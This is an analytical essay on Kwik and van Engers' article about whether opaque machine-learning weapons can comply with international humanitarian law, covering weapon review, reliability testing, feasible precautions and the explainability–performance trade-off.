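# Kwik and van Engers on opaque AI weapons and the law of armed conflict

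## The article, the laws of war it applies and what it means by opacity

International humanitarian law (IHL), or the law of armed conflict, limits how armies may fight. States wrote down most of its rules on targeting in 1977, long before anyone could put modern machine learning into a weapon. A machine-learning program picks up patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, and often nobody, including its programmers, can understand how it works. In *Algorithmic fog of war*, Kwik and Van Engers (2021) ask whether a state may lawfully use such software in weapons. They conclude that no rule of IHL bans it, but that a weapon nobody can understand at all makes key legal duties hard or impossible to meet, from testing the weapon to investigating after something has gone wrong.

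Both authors were at the University of Amsterdam's law faculty when the article came out in the *Journal of Future Robot Life*. Jonathan Kwik is a lawyer who defended a doctorate on the lawful use of autonomous weapons in February 2024, with Van Engers among his supervisors. He now helps to draft a manual on the international law of AI in warfare, according to *Dr Jonathan Kwik*, his staff profile at the Asser Institute. Tom van Engers comes from computing. According to *Tom van Engers*, his page at the Dutch applied-research organisation TNO, he has worked on AI and law since 1983, with both hand-built and data-driven systems. In *I am bridging the gap between the technical and the legal domains* (2024), an Asser Institute interview from the day of his defence, Kwik said that he would rather reinterpret existing law than call for entirely new laws, an approach the 2021 article already takes.

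The article covers robots, in the textbook sense of machines that act on the physical world. Kwik and Van Engers exclude cyberweapons and digital-only tools that support or replace tactical decisions, such as a system that recommends targets to an officer. They also leave out the other legal objections that such weapons cause unnecessary harm and that they violate the Martens Clause, an old treaty clause that appeals to humanity and public conscience where no specific rule applies.

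### The rules, applied to one attack

Suppose an army wants to destroy an enemy ammunition store in a warehouse across the street from a block of flats. The army has a drone that is an autonomous weapon, meaning that it searches an area, selects a target and attacks it without further human intervention. The four relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes as *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*.

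Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at military targets. The warehouse is one, because its use contributes to the enemy's military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. The flats are not, and if the commander doubts whether enemy soldiers are using them, he has to presume that they aren't. It is also unlawful to attack with a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military target, so using a drone that hits warehouses and flats alike would be a breach even if the commander had sent it to attack the warehouse.

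Proportionality deals with the people in the flats. Their deaths do not automatically make the attack illegal, but the commander must not launch it if it "may be expected" to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". He has to forecast both the harm and the advantage, and he can't forecast much if he doesn't know what his drone will do.

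Under the rule on precautions in attack, the people planning the strike must do everything feasible to verify that the warehouse holds ammunition. They must choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, which might mean using a smaller warhead or striking when the street is empty. They must give a warning if circumstances permit, and cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The ICRC acknowledges in its glossary that people still disagree about which precautions are "feasible".

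Weapon review happens years before the drone is used in war. Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The word "some" matters because a drone could be lawful over open sea but unlawful over a town.

These rules do not all bind the same states. Additional Protocol I had 174 parties in June 2024, according to a United Nations list, and 175 a year later, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed the treaty but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed it. President Reagan told the Senate in 1987 that the treaty was "fundamentally and irreconcilably flawed" (ILA American Branch, 2020).

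Distinction, proportionality and precautions still bind states outside the treaty, because all three also belong to customary law. Customary rules bind every state because states generally follow them as law. The ICRC (2020), for instance, draws its list of targeting rules from both the treaty and custom. Kwik and Van Engers also rely on customary law when they claim that their conclusions apply to any armed force. That claim is weaker for weapon review, because lawyers disagree about whether a state outside the treaty has to hold a formal review. Such a state gains little by skipping one, though, since the ban on inherently indiscriminate weapons binds it anyway.

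### From faster weapons to opaque ones

According to Kwik and Van Engers, armies accept opaque software mainly because they want to act faster and to keep weapons working when communications fail. Military writers often describe combat as a loop in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts (the "OODA loop" of the American strategist John Boyd), and the side that completes the loop faster should win. Automating even one step saves time. It also forces the other side to automate, because humans cannot keep pace with an automated enemy. A remote-controlled drone depends on a radio link, which fails underwater, underground and wherever the enemy jams it, while an autonomous drone can carry on without one. Some writers add the humanitarian claim that machines, which feel no fear or anger, would break the law less often than soldiers do.

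These reasons to automate become reasons for opacity because of where the weapons will have to work. An army that automates because it expects jamming will send its machines into enemy-held places that nobody has mapped for it, quite possibly cities. Kwik and van Engers describe such places with three features from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook. The machine perceives only part of the scene and cannot reliably predict the results of its actions. It shares the space with others, some friendly, some indifferent and some trying to fool it. The scene also changes while the machine is still computing its next action.

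Navigation shows how much this matters. Autonomous vehicles for air and water were developed relatively quickly because they meet few obstacles. On land, a vehicle has to deal with irregular ground, vegetation, unstable surfaces and far more people and machines. When the article appeared, even self-driving cars were struggling, although they can rely on road markings and right-of-way rules, which a vehicle in enemy territory cannot. Israel's Guardium, an unmanned ground vehicle, drove itself only along the Gaza border, a well-mapped strip that changes little. For the drone in the warehouse example, flying over a dense city is no harder than flying over a field, but making sense of what is on the ground is much harder.

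To keep track of which parts of a weapon are automated, Kwik and Van Engers borrow a scheme of five "task areas" from a 2016 primer by Vincent Boulanin:

- Mobility: movement and navigation.
- Health: the machine's own upkeep, such as refuelling or self-repair.
- Interoperability: communication with other machines and people.
- Intelligence: analysis of battlefield data.
- Force: detecting, identifying and engaging targets.

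Most of the legal worry is about the "critical functions", Intelligence and Force. Kwik and van Engers think this focus is too narrow, and the drone example supports them. The drone's navigation software determines the angle from which its camera sees the warehouse, and the drone may use the same perception software to steer and to pick targets. A reviewer who looked only at the targeting code could miss the cause of a bad strike.

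Following Russell and Norvig, Kwik and van Engers give three situations in which hand-written rules cope badly and designers turn to machine learning: when they cannot anticipate every scenario, when they cannot anticipate how conditions will change (an adversary will change them deliberately), and when they don't know how to write the program. The legal scholar Yavar Bathaee compares the last of these to riding a bicycle, which people learn by practice rather than from an explanation. Judging whether a civilian who approaches aggressively is a threat is somewhat similar. A designer can train a system on examples until it performs well without anyone writing down the rule it follows, so nobody can read that rule afterwards.

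This reasoning is plausible, but it fits some weapons better than others. Speed matters most in defence against missiles and other projectiles, which automated interceptors have provided for decades. Kwik and van Engers write that most automation in that period went into simple tasks with clear rules, so the need for speed does not by itself lead an army to use opaque systems. The reason to use them is to have a machine choose targets in a complex environment. The authors also overstate the link in their abstract, where they write that complex environments "necessitate" more opaque solutions. In the body they call the turn to machine learning highly likely, possibly in combination with hand-written models, which is about as much as their evidence supports. Later developments have supported their view. In the 2024 Asser Institute interview, Kwik said that armies were already using data-driven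 AI for targeting on the battlefield, though he included software that processes intelligence as well as weapons.

### What opacity means

Kwik and Van Engers call a system opaque when people can see what goes into it and what comes out, but have a limited grasp of how it gets from one to the other. Bathaee separates weak black boxes, which still allow a loose ranking of the internal variables by importance, from strong ones, which are completely opaque. If the drone were a weak black box, its engineers might be able to tell that the shape of the roof had counted for more than the trucks parked outside, but they could not tell this if it were a strong one.

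A single model or a whole system can be opaque, and the article is mostly about systems. A weapon may combine several models, each built from smaller ones. An engineer might fully understand the drone's roof-recogniser and its vehicle-recogniser without knowing why the two together led the drone to fire.

Kwik and van Engers trace opacity to two causes, the number of variables and the complexity of the model. People can picture at most three dimensions, so nobody can visualise a model with 17 variables. A complex model such as a deep neural network can contain thousands of artificial neurons, none of which determines the output alone. Complexity is the more convincing cause, because a model that simply adds up 17 weighted factors is impossible to draw, yet anyone can read the weights and see what it does. A large number of variables makes a model opaque mainly when the variables interact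 in complicated ways.

Two design choices add to the problem by reducing predictability, meaning how well users can tell what the system will do under given conditions. Some systems go on learning in the field, which helps them adapt to enemy tactics but means that the drone over the warehouse differs somewhat from the one the engineers tested. Others include deliberate randomness so that the enemy can't learn their patterns and exploit them. The same scene can then produce different behaviour on different days, so a user who has watched the drone do the right thing once can be less sure that it will do so again.

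Kwik and van Engers write about software that people cannot follow even with full access to it. A neural network can be opaque even when all its code is public, so declassifying it would not make it understandable. One definition they quote, from Christoph Molnar, describes a black box as a system that "does not reveal its internal mechanisms". That would also fit a missile with classified but ordinary code, which is secret rather than opaque because its makers understand it.

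Opacity also differs from unpredictability. A drone instructed to "turn left or right at random" is completely transparent, but nobody can tell which way it will turn. A neural network that has correctly identified the same type of tank in ten thousand varied trials is opaque, yet rather predictable in similar conditions. Kwik and Van Engers tend to conflate the two. At one point they write that complex tasks bring "a greater degree of uncertainty and predictability", where they must mean unpredictability. The difference matters because the rules on attacks depend on what a commander can expect, so opacity is a problem for those rules only so far as it makes those expectations less reliable. A 2024 United Nations report records the ICRC's recommendation that new rules prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, with no mention of opaque ones.

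The phrase "fog of war" appears in the article's title but not in its body. It traditionally refers to a commander's uncertainty about the enemy and the state of the battle. An algorithmic version would presumably be a commander's uncertainty about his own weapon, which fits what the article describes.

### How firmly the authors conclude

Kwik and Van Engers state their conclusion more strongly in some places than in others. In the abstract, they write that the use of fully opaque AI "could violate international law", but in the introduction they say without qualification that fully opaque AI is "inconsistent with State obligations under IHL". In the closing section, they write that many of the duties become "difficult if not impossible to fulfil", and that "an argument could be made" that no state can use such systems and remain fully within the law. A paragraph later, they say it is "clear"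 that sacrificing all interpretability for performance would not conform to IHL.

Opacity would rule a weapon out only if it made a legal duty impossible to fulfil, since a careful state can still fulfil a difficult one. It is fairest to judge Kwik and van Engers by the wording "an argument could be made", because most of their article shows how opacity complicates a duty, and some of the duties, above all precautions, require only what is feasible.

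Even the firmest version of the claim applies only to "fully opaque" AI, which Kwik and van Engers define as AI with no degree of interpretability. Engineers who fly a drone past a thousand warehouses and a thousand blocks of flats will learn something about which changes in its inputs change its behaviour, even if they never see inside it. Kwik and van Engers treat this input-output understanding as a level of interpretability. On that reading, a thoroughly tested weapon is hardly ever fully opaque, and most of the AI weapons that armies are likely to buy are only partly opaque. For these weapons, the authors ask for a balance between interpretability and performance but do not say where it lies.

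## Reliability, legal review and the trade-off between performance and explainability

Kwik and van Engers first consider whether a weapon is lawful in itself, before anyone has chosen a target. Some weapons, such as poison, are unlawful wherever an army uses them. In *Algorithmic fog of war* they imagine a machine that fires poison darts. The darts would make it illegal, and the same software would be unobjectionable in a machine that fires ordinary bullets. Software is more likely to make a weapon unlawful by making it indiscriminate, meaning that it can't tell military targets from civilian ones, or that nobody can aim it at a specific military target or control its effects.

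Laid out in steps, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An indiscriminate weapon is unlawful.
2. To show that a weapon is not indiscriminate, a state needs evidence that it is reliable (that it will probably perform satisfactorily for a given time under specified conditions).
3. Much of that evidence comes from tests, and no set of tests covers every situation.
4. If nobody understands how the weapon works, nobody can say how it will behave in the situations that the testers left out.
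5. So a state cannot show that a fully opaque weapon is lawful.

The ban on indiscriminate weapons is undisputed. The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that states must never use weapons "incapable of distinguishing between civilian and military targets". It is less clear whether a state must prove that a weapon can make this distinction, because the ban covers only weapons that are indiscriminate, and an unproven weapon may still be accurate. Kwik and van Engers quote Switzerland's view that it "must be possible to ensure" that a weapon will not produce unlawful outcomes, but that is one government's position. The weapon review required by Article 36 is a firmer basis for a duty to find out. A state that fields an accurate drone without checking it therefore breaks the duty to review, if that duty binds it, but not the ban on indiscriminate weapons.

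### The Orkan rockets and the missing number

The article's example of an indiscriminate weapon is the M-87 Orkan, an unguided rocket. Croatian Serb forces fired Orkans with cluster warheads into Zagreb in May 1995, and in 2007 the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal in The Hague found that the rocket could not hit specific targets there. The launchers were about 50 kilometres away, at the far end of the rocket's range, and the judges tied their finding to that distance. The same rocket fired at an armoured column in open country might have been lawful. This fits the view, which Kwik and van Engers share, that reviewers should judge a weapon's reliability for the environment where the army plans to use it.

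The Orkan is a less useful example for opacity. Engineers understood why it scattered and how widely, and that knowledge was part of the case against it. The judgment established that an inaccurate weapon is unlawful in a city, but it gives no guidance on an accurate weapon that nobody understands.

Kwik and van Engers write that a weapon is unlawful if there is "more than a remote possibility" that it will behave in an unforeseeable way. They also concede that the law does not demand perfect accuracy, since no weapon has ever had it, and that an isolated malfunction does not make a weapon unlawful if it performs well overall. These statements are compatible only if someone defines "remote". Kwik and van Engers do not define it, but they urge the international community to consider a quantitative standard.

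The failure rate of whatever the AI weapon replaces is an obvious benchmark, but I doubt it would settle the matter, because the two kinds of weapon fail differently. A shell that misses usually lands near its target, so a commander can keep it away from the flats. A drone that mistakes the flats for the warehouse will hit them precisely, so two weapons with the same failure rate could kill very different numbers of civilians.

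### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose the engineers fly the drone past 300 buildings and it identifies every one correctly. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 300 correct results in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For a failure rate of 1%, that chance is about 4.9%. The engineers can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. A single failure among the 300 would raise that limit to about 1.6%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require about 3,000 trials without a failure, and lowering it to 0.01% would require about 30,000.

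This calculation depends on two assumptions that are hard to satisfy. The trials have to be independent, and 300 flights past the same warehouse on the same afternoon are closer to one trial than to 300. The trials also have to resemble the conditions of the war. If the engineers did all their testing in summer, snow lies on the ground for a fifth of the campaign, and the drone gets half of all snow-covered buildings wrong, its failure rate over the campaign is at least 10%, even if it passed all 300 tests.

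Kwik and van Engers make the same point without calculations. Real inputs can differ greatly from the training data, especially where that data was sparse. They quote the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, who say that nobody can list every scenario in which a complex system may fail.

An explanation helps here because it lets engineers extrapolate. Someone who understands ballistics can work out roughly how an Orkan will scatter at a range nobody has tested. Nobody can do that for an opaque drone, but if the engineers discovered that it recognises warehouses by their large pale roofs, they would suspect that snow-covered flats might fool it and could test it in snow. Kwik and van Engers compare this to an exam in which students have to show their working, so that the examiner can tell who understood the subject and who misunderstood it but got the answer right.

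Engineers still need tests alongside the explanation, because it gives no failure rate and a plausible but false explanation would lead them to test the wrong thing. Opacity does not always make the test evidence inadequate, as the fourth step of the argument suggests. A state can test more widely, or use the weapon only in conditions close to those of the tests. An opaque weapon might pass review for guarding a fixed strip of empty desert, though it would fail for use in a city.

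### Weapon review in practice

The main remedy Kwik and van Engers propose is to build in explainability during development, when engineers can still fix a fault or reject the weapon. Engineers can either choose a model that people can interpret or add explanations to one they can't. With Tomasz Zurek, Kwik and van Engers also sketched a hypothetical targeting system to show what an early start might look like. It combines learned and hand-written knowledge (Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*). People could read the hand-written part, though the learned part might remain opaque.

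All this assumes that states review their new weapons. Article 36 binds most states, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites a 2019 count in which fewer than 20 countries were known to do so. Among states outside the treaty, only the United States and Israel are known to conduct reviews, and the United States says it does so as a matter of policy. States usually keep their reviews secret, so outsiders can't tell how rigorous they are.

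Buchan, a professor of international law at Reading, argues that even states outside the treaty must check a weapon before fielding it, because the Geneva Conventions oblige every state to "ensure respect" for IHL. He thinks this duty is narrower than Article 36, which applies from the moment a state begins to study a weapon. A state with only the narrower duty therefore need not review the weapon until it is finished, when explainability is hardest to add.

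Buchan largely agrees with Kwik and van Engers about black boxes. He writes that even if tests show that a weapon distinguishes very well between soldiers and civilians, without a technical explanation its compliance "may be more luck than judgement". That criticism is fair for untested conditions but too harsh for tested ones, where 300 successes in a row are very unlikely to be luck. He adds three other difficulties: biased or incomplete training data, systems that keep learning after the review, and enemies who deceive the software, for instance by altering a school bus so that the system classifies it as a military transport.

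Buchan puts the burden on the technical experts to satisfy the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewer may have to restrict the weapon to defensive use, stable environments or direct human control. If such limits are impossible or inadequate, the reviewer may have to refuse approval.

Kwik and van Engers also recommend approval with conditions, which Buchan illustrates with an autonomous vehicle armed with a machine gun. The vehicle can tell soldiers from civilians when it drives slowly over stable ground in good weather, but it is far less accurate at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer approves the vehicle and gives commanders a checklist so that they deploy it only in suitable conditions.

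The vehicle is an easy case because the reviewer knows what makes it fail. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that opacity may make it impossible to set such limits, since users may not know which mistakes could occur, or why. A cautious reviewer can partly address this by permitting use only in conditions that the engineers have tested. But the reviewer will describe those conditions in terms that matter to people, such as weather, speed and terrain, while the software may be sensitive to something that nobody thought to write down, such as the colour of the roofs.

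Updates also complicate legal review. Buchan thinks that a state must review a weapon again after a material change, but not continuously. Fitting a lighter body to a drone to save fuel is not a material change, but altering defensive software so that it can pursue an enemy through the enemy's own networks is. Retraining a neural network is harder to classify because the engineers may not know what has changed until they have repeated the tests. Wood and Rebera note that a model retrained every few weeks or months may be obsolete before its review is finished. Australia already plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service, which seems the safer policy for weapons that keep learning.

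The remaining remedy is to tell users about the weaknesses that the engineers found. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence systems shot down two friendly aircraft. Investigators found that the developers had paid too little attention to discovering the system's weaknesses, so the operators did not know about them and could not guard against them. The Patriot ran on ordinary software rather than a neural network, and somebody could have explained it to the operators, but explainability is of little use if nobody looks for the faults and tells users about them.

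### The 2023 answer: minimums first, then performance

In 2021 Kwik and van Engers acknowledged that it might seem odd to give up any performance if a better weapon would save more lives. In their 2023 book chapter, *Performance or Explainability?*, they argue that IHL sets minimums for both performance and explainability, and that once a weapon meets both, the state should put performance first.

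The abstract mentions four tenets behind this rule and an example of model choice, but does not give them. According to a summary by the Asser Institute (2024), the legal principles from which Kwik and van Engers derive their guideline include the ban on indiscriminate weapons and the duty to minimise risk to civilians. The summary also explains that performance matters legally as well as militarily, because a weapon that performs worse is less reliable and makes more errors.

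The following four models and the numbers are invented to show how the rule would work for the drone. Suppose the law required at least 95% correct identifications and an explainability score of at least 4 out of 10.

| Invented model | Correct identifications | Explainability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 88% | 10 | Fails on performance |
| Simple learned model | 96% | 8 | Meets both minimums |
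| Neural network with built-in explanations | 98% | 5 | Meets both minimums; chosen |
| Large opaque network | 99.5% | 1 | Fails on explainability |

Under the rule, the army would choose the network with built-in explanations. The simple model is easier to understand, but its extra explainability doesn't count once both models meet the minimum. More uncomfortably, the rule also excludes the large opaque network. On these figures, the army would make four times as many mistakes for the sake of explainability, because the chosen model gets 20 buildings in a thousand wrong and the opaque one gets 5.

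The best defence of that result is that the 99.5% comes from tests. If the army doesn't know how the network works, it has less reason to trust the figure outside the test conditions. I find this persuasive for a drone in an unfamiliar city, but much less so for a weapon whose surroundings hardly vary. Explainability also makes it easier to hold users to account, as the Asser Institute points out.

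The choice therefore depends almost entirely on the minimums. If the required explainability score were 1, the army would choose the opaque network. If the law required 99% accuracy as well as a score of 4, the army could use none of the four. It is not clear that IHL sets any minimum for explainability in the sense of understanding how a model works inside. Liivoja (2025), in *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law*, writes that IHL requires no specific level of technical understanding, so a soldier does not have to know the physics of projectiles. He argues that people do need to understand a weapon's effects, capabilities and limitations, because they can't take proper precautions otherwise.

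That looks much closer to input-output understanding than to an account of the network's inner workings. If the law requires only that, a thoroughly tested opaque network might meet the minimum after all, and the 2023 rule would usually favour the weapon that performs best.

### Does explainability really cost performance?

The 2023 rule matters only if explainability and performance conflict, because otherwise nobody would have to choose between them. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputed that conflict in a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. She argued that when the data are a carefully prepared table of meaningful facts, simple models often do about as well as complex ones. She also warned that explanations added to a black box afterwards can misrepresent what it does, and argued that people should therefore base high-stakes decisions on models they can understand from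 the start.

Later work does not settle whether there is a general trade-off between performance and explainability. In *Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!*, Wanner, Herm and colleagues (2021) found empirically that the trade-off depended on the situation, so a ranking of algorithms that holds for one application may not hold for another. Hammann and Wouters (2025) still describe a general trade-off in which the most accurate models are usually not very explainable. Wood and Rebera (2026) write that small learned models may be transparent, but that people cannot in practice understand the inner workings of sufficiently large ones. None of these works measures the trade-off in a weapon.

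The answer probably differs between parts of the drone. Its camera produces millions of pixels rather than a table of meaningful facts, so Rudin's argument about tables does not carry over directly. Her group has built image classifiers that justify a label by matching parts of a picture to examples from the training data, with accuracy close to that of ordinary networks, but sorting photographs of birds is much easier than finding a hidden enemy ammunition store. Once the drone has turned the pixels into a list of objects, a simple model might well decide what to do about them with little loss of accuracy. An army that says it had to use an opaque model for the whole chain should have to show that it tried simpler alternatives.

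Some of the sacrifices that Kwik and van Engers ask for have little to do with the choice of model. They suggest that states may have to stop a weapon from learning in the field, or remove deliberate randomness from its behaviour. Both changes would make the weapon less versatile and more predictable, but a neural network is no easier to understand once it stops learning.

### What governments have agreed

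Official texts call for explainability in general terms but do not specify how much is enough. NATO's 2021 AI strategy lists six principles of responsible use, including reliability and "explainability and traceability". It calls for well-defined uses and for ways to review, verify and validate systems. NATO revised the strategy in July 2024 and kept the principles. The United States sponsored the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and about 60 states have endorsed it. The declaration calls on states to ensure that personnel understand a system's capabilities and limitations, that methods and data sources are auditable, that systems are tested throughout their lives, and that a system can be switched off if it behaves in unintended ways.

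Neither text is legally binding, and neither contains anything like the numerical standard that Kwik and van Engers wanted. Liivoja compares seven sets of such principles and finds that they overlap with the law in some places and go beyond it in others. None of the seven has a separate heading for predictability, although the ICRC has proposed a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. The nearest headings are reliability and governability, which is the ability to detect and stop unintended behaviour.

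The obvious place to turn such principles into law is the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus. At their review conference in November 2026, they failed to open negotiations on binding rules for autonomous weapons. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. The members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Their expert group will keep drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the text should be binding, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Kwik and van Engers wrote in 2021 that it was unrealistic to expect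 a new treaty soon, and so far they have been right.

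## Foreseeing what a weapon will do and taking precautions in attack

A drone that has passed its legal review can still be used in an unlawful attack. Kwik and van Engers give the example of such an attack, in which an army fires lawful precision weapons at a whole neighbourhood because one flat there is used to store arms.

The central argument of *Algorithmic fog of war* is about the stage when a commander decides whether and how to attack. Whether his decision is lawful depends on what he could expect at the time. To know what to expect, he has to foresee how the weapon will respond to the place, the people in it and the enemy. If the weapon is fully opaque, he can't do that, so he can't properly forecast civilian harm or take steps to reduce it.

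The treaty's wording supports the claim about expectations. Article 51 of *Additional Protocol I* (1977) bans attacks "not directed at a specific military objective" and attacks that "may be expected to cause" excessive civilian harm. Under Article 57, planners must "do everything feasible to verify" that a target is military. They must also take "all feasible precautions in the choice of means and methods of attack" to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. As Kwik and van Engers acknowledge, a commander does not break these rules through bad luck or a reasonable mistake. But he must consider everything he should know about the target, the available weapons and the conditions that affect their accuracy.

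With artillery, those conditions are familiar ones like wind, visibility and distance. An AI weapon adds others. In the warehouse example, the commander would need to know whether the drone behaves differently when the street is crowded, and to guess how the enemy might try to fool it and how well it would perform if they did.

Still, he can sometimes forecast the harm without understanding the targeting software. Suppose the drone carries one small warhead, and a separate, simple program keeps it inside the warehouse compound, where four civilian watchmen work at night. At worst, the drone will kill the four watchmen, and he can weigh that against the value of destroying the ammunition. If the search area includes the flats, the drone could kill far more people, and he needs to know how likely it is to hit them. Opacity therefore matters most when many civilians are within the weapon's reach.

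A commander who lacks information he needs about a weapon can't claim that he expected no harm. The legal standard is a reasonable commander in the same position, who would not treat ignorance as evidence of safety.

### What "feasible" means

The duty to take precautions covers only feasible ones, but Additional Protocol I does not define "feasible". According to Griffiths (2021), in *Feasible precautions during urban attacks*, the negotiators could not agree on a definition. Belgium, Canada, the United Kingdom and others supplied one when they ratified the treaty. The amended *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the use of Mines, Booby-Traps* of 1996 defines feasible precautions in much the same way, as those that are "practicable or practically possible", taking into account all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*,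 an entry in an online handbook on cyber law, also traces the definition to two weapons protocols of 1980.

Kwik and van Engers mention feasibility only in passing and do not define it, which leaves them open to the objection that opacity would excuse the commander. On this view, if nobody can foresee what the drone will do, any precaution that depends on foreseeing it is impossible, and he does not owe an impossible precaution. They do not rule this out in their closing section, where they say only that a commander who doesn't understand his weapon can take "only so many effective precautions".

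The best reply is that choosing the weapon is itself a precaution. The commander can't foresee what the drone will do because he chose an opaque one, and Article 57 applies to that choice too. Griffiths, a British Army major, says that an attacker who can't use drones to verify a target may not ignore other practical ways of doing so, such as sending soldiers to look. If precision weapons won't work, the attacker must consider alternatives, including ones he would rather avoid. He may have to use a precision weapon he wanted to save for another battle, if the benefit to civilians is great enough. By the same reasoning, a commander who could destroy the warehouse with a remote-controlled drone can't choose the opaque one and then plead that he couldn't foresee what it would do.

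This reply works only if he has a better alternative. Griffiths cites the Indian delegation's view that the rules do not require precautions beyond an army's capabilities. The enemy may be jamming the radio link, and a ground raid might end in a street battle that kills more civilians than the drone would. The weapon he understands best may not be the safest either, since unguided shells may hit the flats even if the gunner knows exactly why they scatter. Article 57 favours the weapon that will probably harm fewer civilians, which could be a well-tested opaque drone.

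If the opaque drone is the only option, the duty to take precautions shrinks, but the ban on disproportionate attacks still applies in full because it doesn't depend on what is feasible. A commander who reasonably expects excessive harm must call off the attack, even if he has no other weapon. So the objection holds against some individual precautions, but it doesn't give an army general permission to use weapons whose behaviour it can't predict.

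### What the commander has to know

Kwik and van Engers do not expect a commander to study a neural network under fire. He would need advanced technical knowledge or an expert beside him, and neither could do much in the time available. They write that demanding interpretation at this point would probably be neither reasonable nor efficient. He needs a reasonable understanding of how the weapon will work in the situation he faces. Following a suggestion by Keeley, they think input-output understanding would probably be enough, meaning that he knows how the surroundings and his own instructions change what the weapon does. Engineers should work this out during design and testing, then pass it on.

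This concession greatly narrows the central argument. A commander can know that snow makes his drone unreliable without anyone knowing why. He might be able to do his duty without understanding the drone's inner workings, but not if he knew nothing about how it responds to its surroundings.

The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are also weak evidence against opacity. Kwik and van Engers believe that the operators could have prevented them if they had known the system's weaknesses. A list of the situations in which the Patriot was likely to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat would have helped, even without any explanation of the software.

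### Wood's objection

The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood goes further in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024). He argues that explanations help the engineers who design and repair a weapon but do little for the soldiers who use it, who need predictability, training and practised teamwork with the machine. Wood does not cite Kwik and van Engers, but his claim bears directly on their central argument.

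Wood begins with the autonomous weapons that armies have used for decades, most of which contain no AI. An anti-radiation missile, for example, homes in on radar signals. A soldier who knows when the missile works and when it doesn't can use it responsibly without being able to explain its choices. He then turns to opaque systems. Nobody can know exactly what a drone will do in an unmapped tunnel, because nobody knows what it will meet there, but the same is true of a soldier. It is more useful to ask what the drone will do if it meets a given thing.

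If the drone works without supervision, an explanation during the mission is useless because nobody is there to read it. An explanation given before the mission would have to cover every angle, temperature and kind of light that might affect the drone's decisions, so it would be either too long to use or incomplete.

If a person supervises the drone, explanations can do harm. Wood borrows an example from Cynthia Rudin in which an image classifier produced two heat maps of the same photograph of a dog. One showed the parts that suggested a Siberian husky and the other the parts that suggested a transverse flute, but the maps looked almost the same. A soldier who saw only the husky map might think the classification was well founded, though the classifier could produce a similar map for an absurd answer. Fuller explanations might expose such faults, but soldiers have no time to read them in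 combat. Wood also worries that commanders will treat explainability as a formality and put people who barely know the systems in charge of them.

His alternative is to treat the soldier like the handler of a combat dog. The handler can't read the dog's mind, but after training with it for years, he knows when it will obey and when it is likely to misbehave. An animal psychologist might be better than the handler at explaining the dog's behaviour but worse at predicting it. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy, but doubts he could teach a stranger to do so by describing them.

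His example of failed teamwork is the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. He blames overconfidence in the ship's combat system, a poor interface and bad communication between units, problems that an explanation of the software would not have fixed.

Wood is right that a prediction can be reliable without an explanation, and Kwik and van Engers already concede most of what follows from this. All three think explanations are useful mainly in the laboratory, before a weapon is used in war and after something has gone wrong. They disagree about where the commander's knowledge should come from, with Kwik and van Engers relying on test results and written restrictions, and Wood on long experience with the particular system.

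Experience is harder to get with a drone than with a dog. A drone that explodes on its target flies only once, so a handler can get to know the model but not the individual drone. Engineers may also retrain the software every few weeks, making the handler's experience partly out of date. Familiarity might even mislead him, because good behavior on a hundred clear days doesn't show how a drone will behave in snow. Wood avoids part of this difficulty by assuming systems that do not learn in the field. He also expects thorough testing as well as teamwork, and his argument would be much weaker without the testing.

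### Two drones

A hypothetical case shows how much explanation matters once a weapon has been tested well. Nobody can explain drone A's choices, but engineers have flown it thousands of times in all kinds of weather. It picks the wrong building once in a thousand flights on clear days and once in five when snow covers the roofs. Drone B gives accurate reasons for every choice and made no mistakes in testing, but the engineers have flown it only 200 times, always in summer.

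The commander can use drone A on a clear day, when the risk is 0.1%, and wait or find another weapon in snow, when the risk is 20%. If there were snow on three days in ten and nobody had told him that it mattered, his average risk would be (0.7 × 0.1%) + (0.3 × 20%), or about 6%. Knowing this one failure condition and acting on it reduces the risk about sixtyfold, even without an explanation of why the drone fails in snow.

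For drone B, 200 flights without a mistake show with 95% confidence that the failure rate in summer is below about 1.5%, but they show almost nothing about winter. If its reasons show that it relies on pale roofs, the engineers may suspect a problem with snow, but the commander still has no winter failure rate for his forecast. Drone A is the better choice for an attack in familiar conditions.

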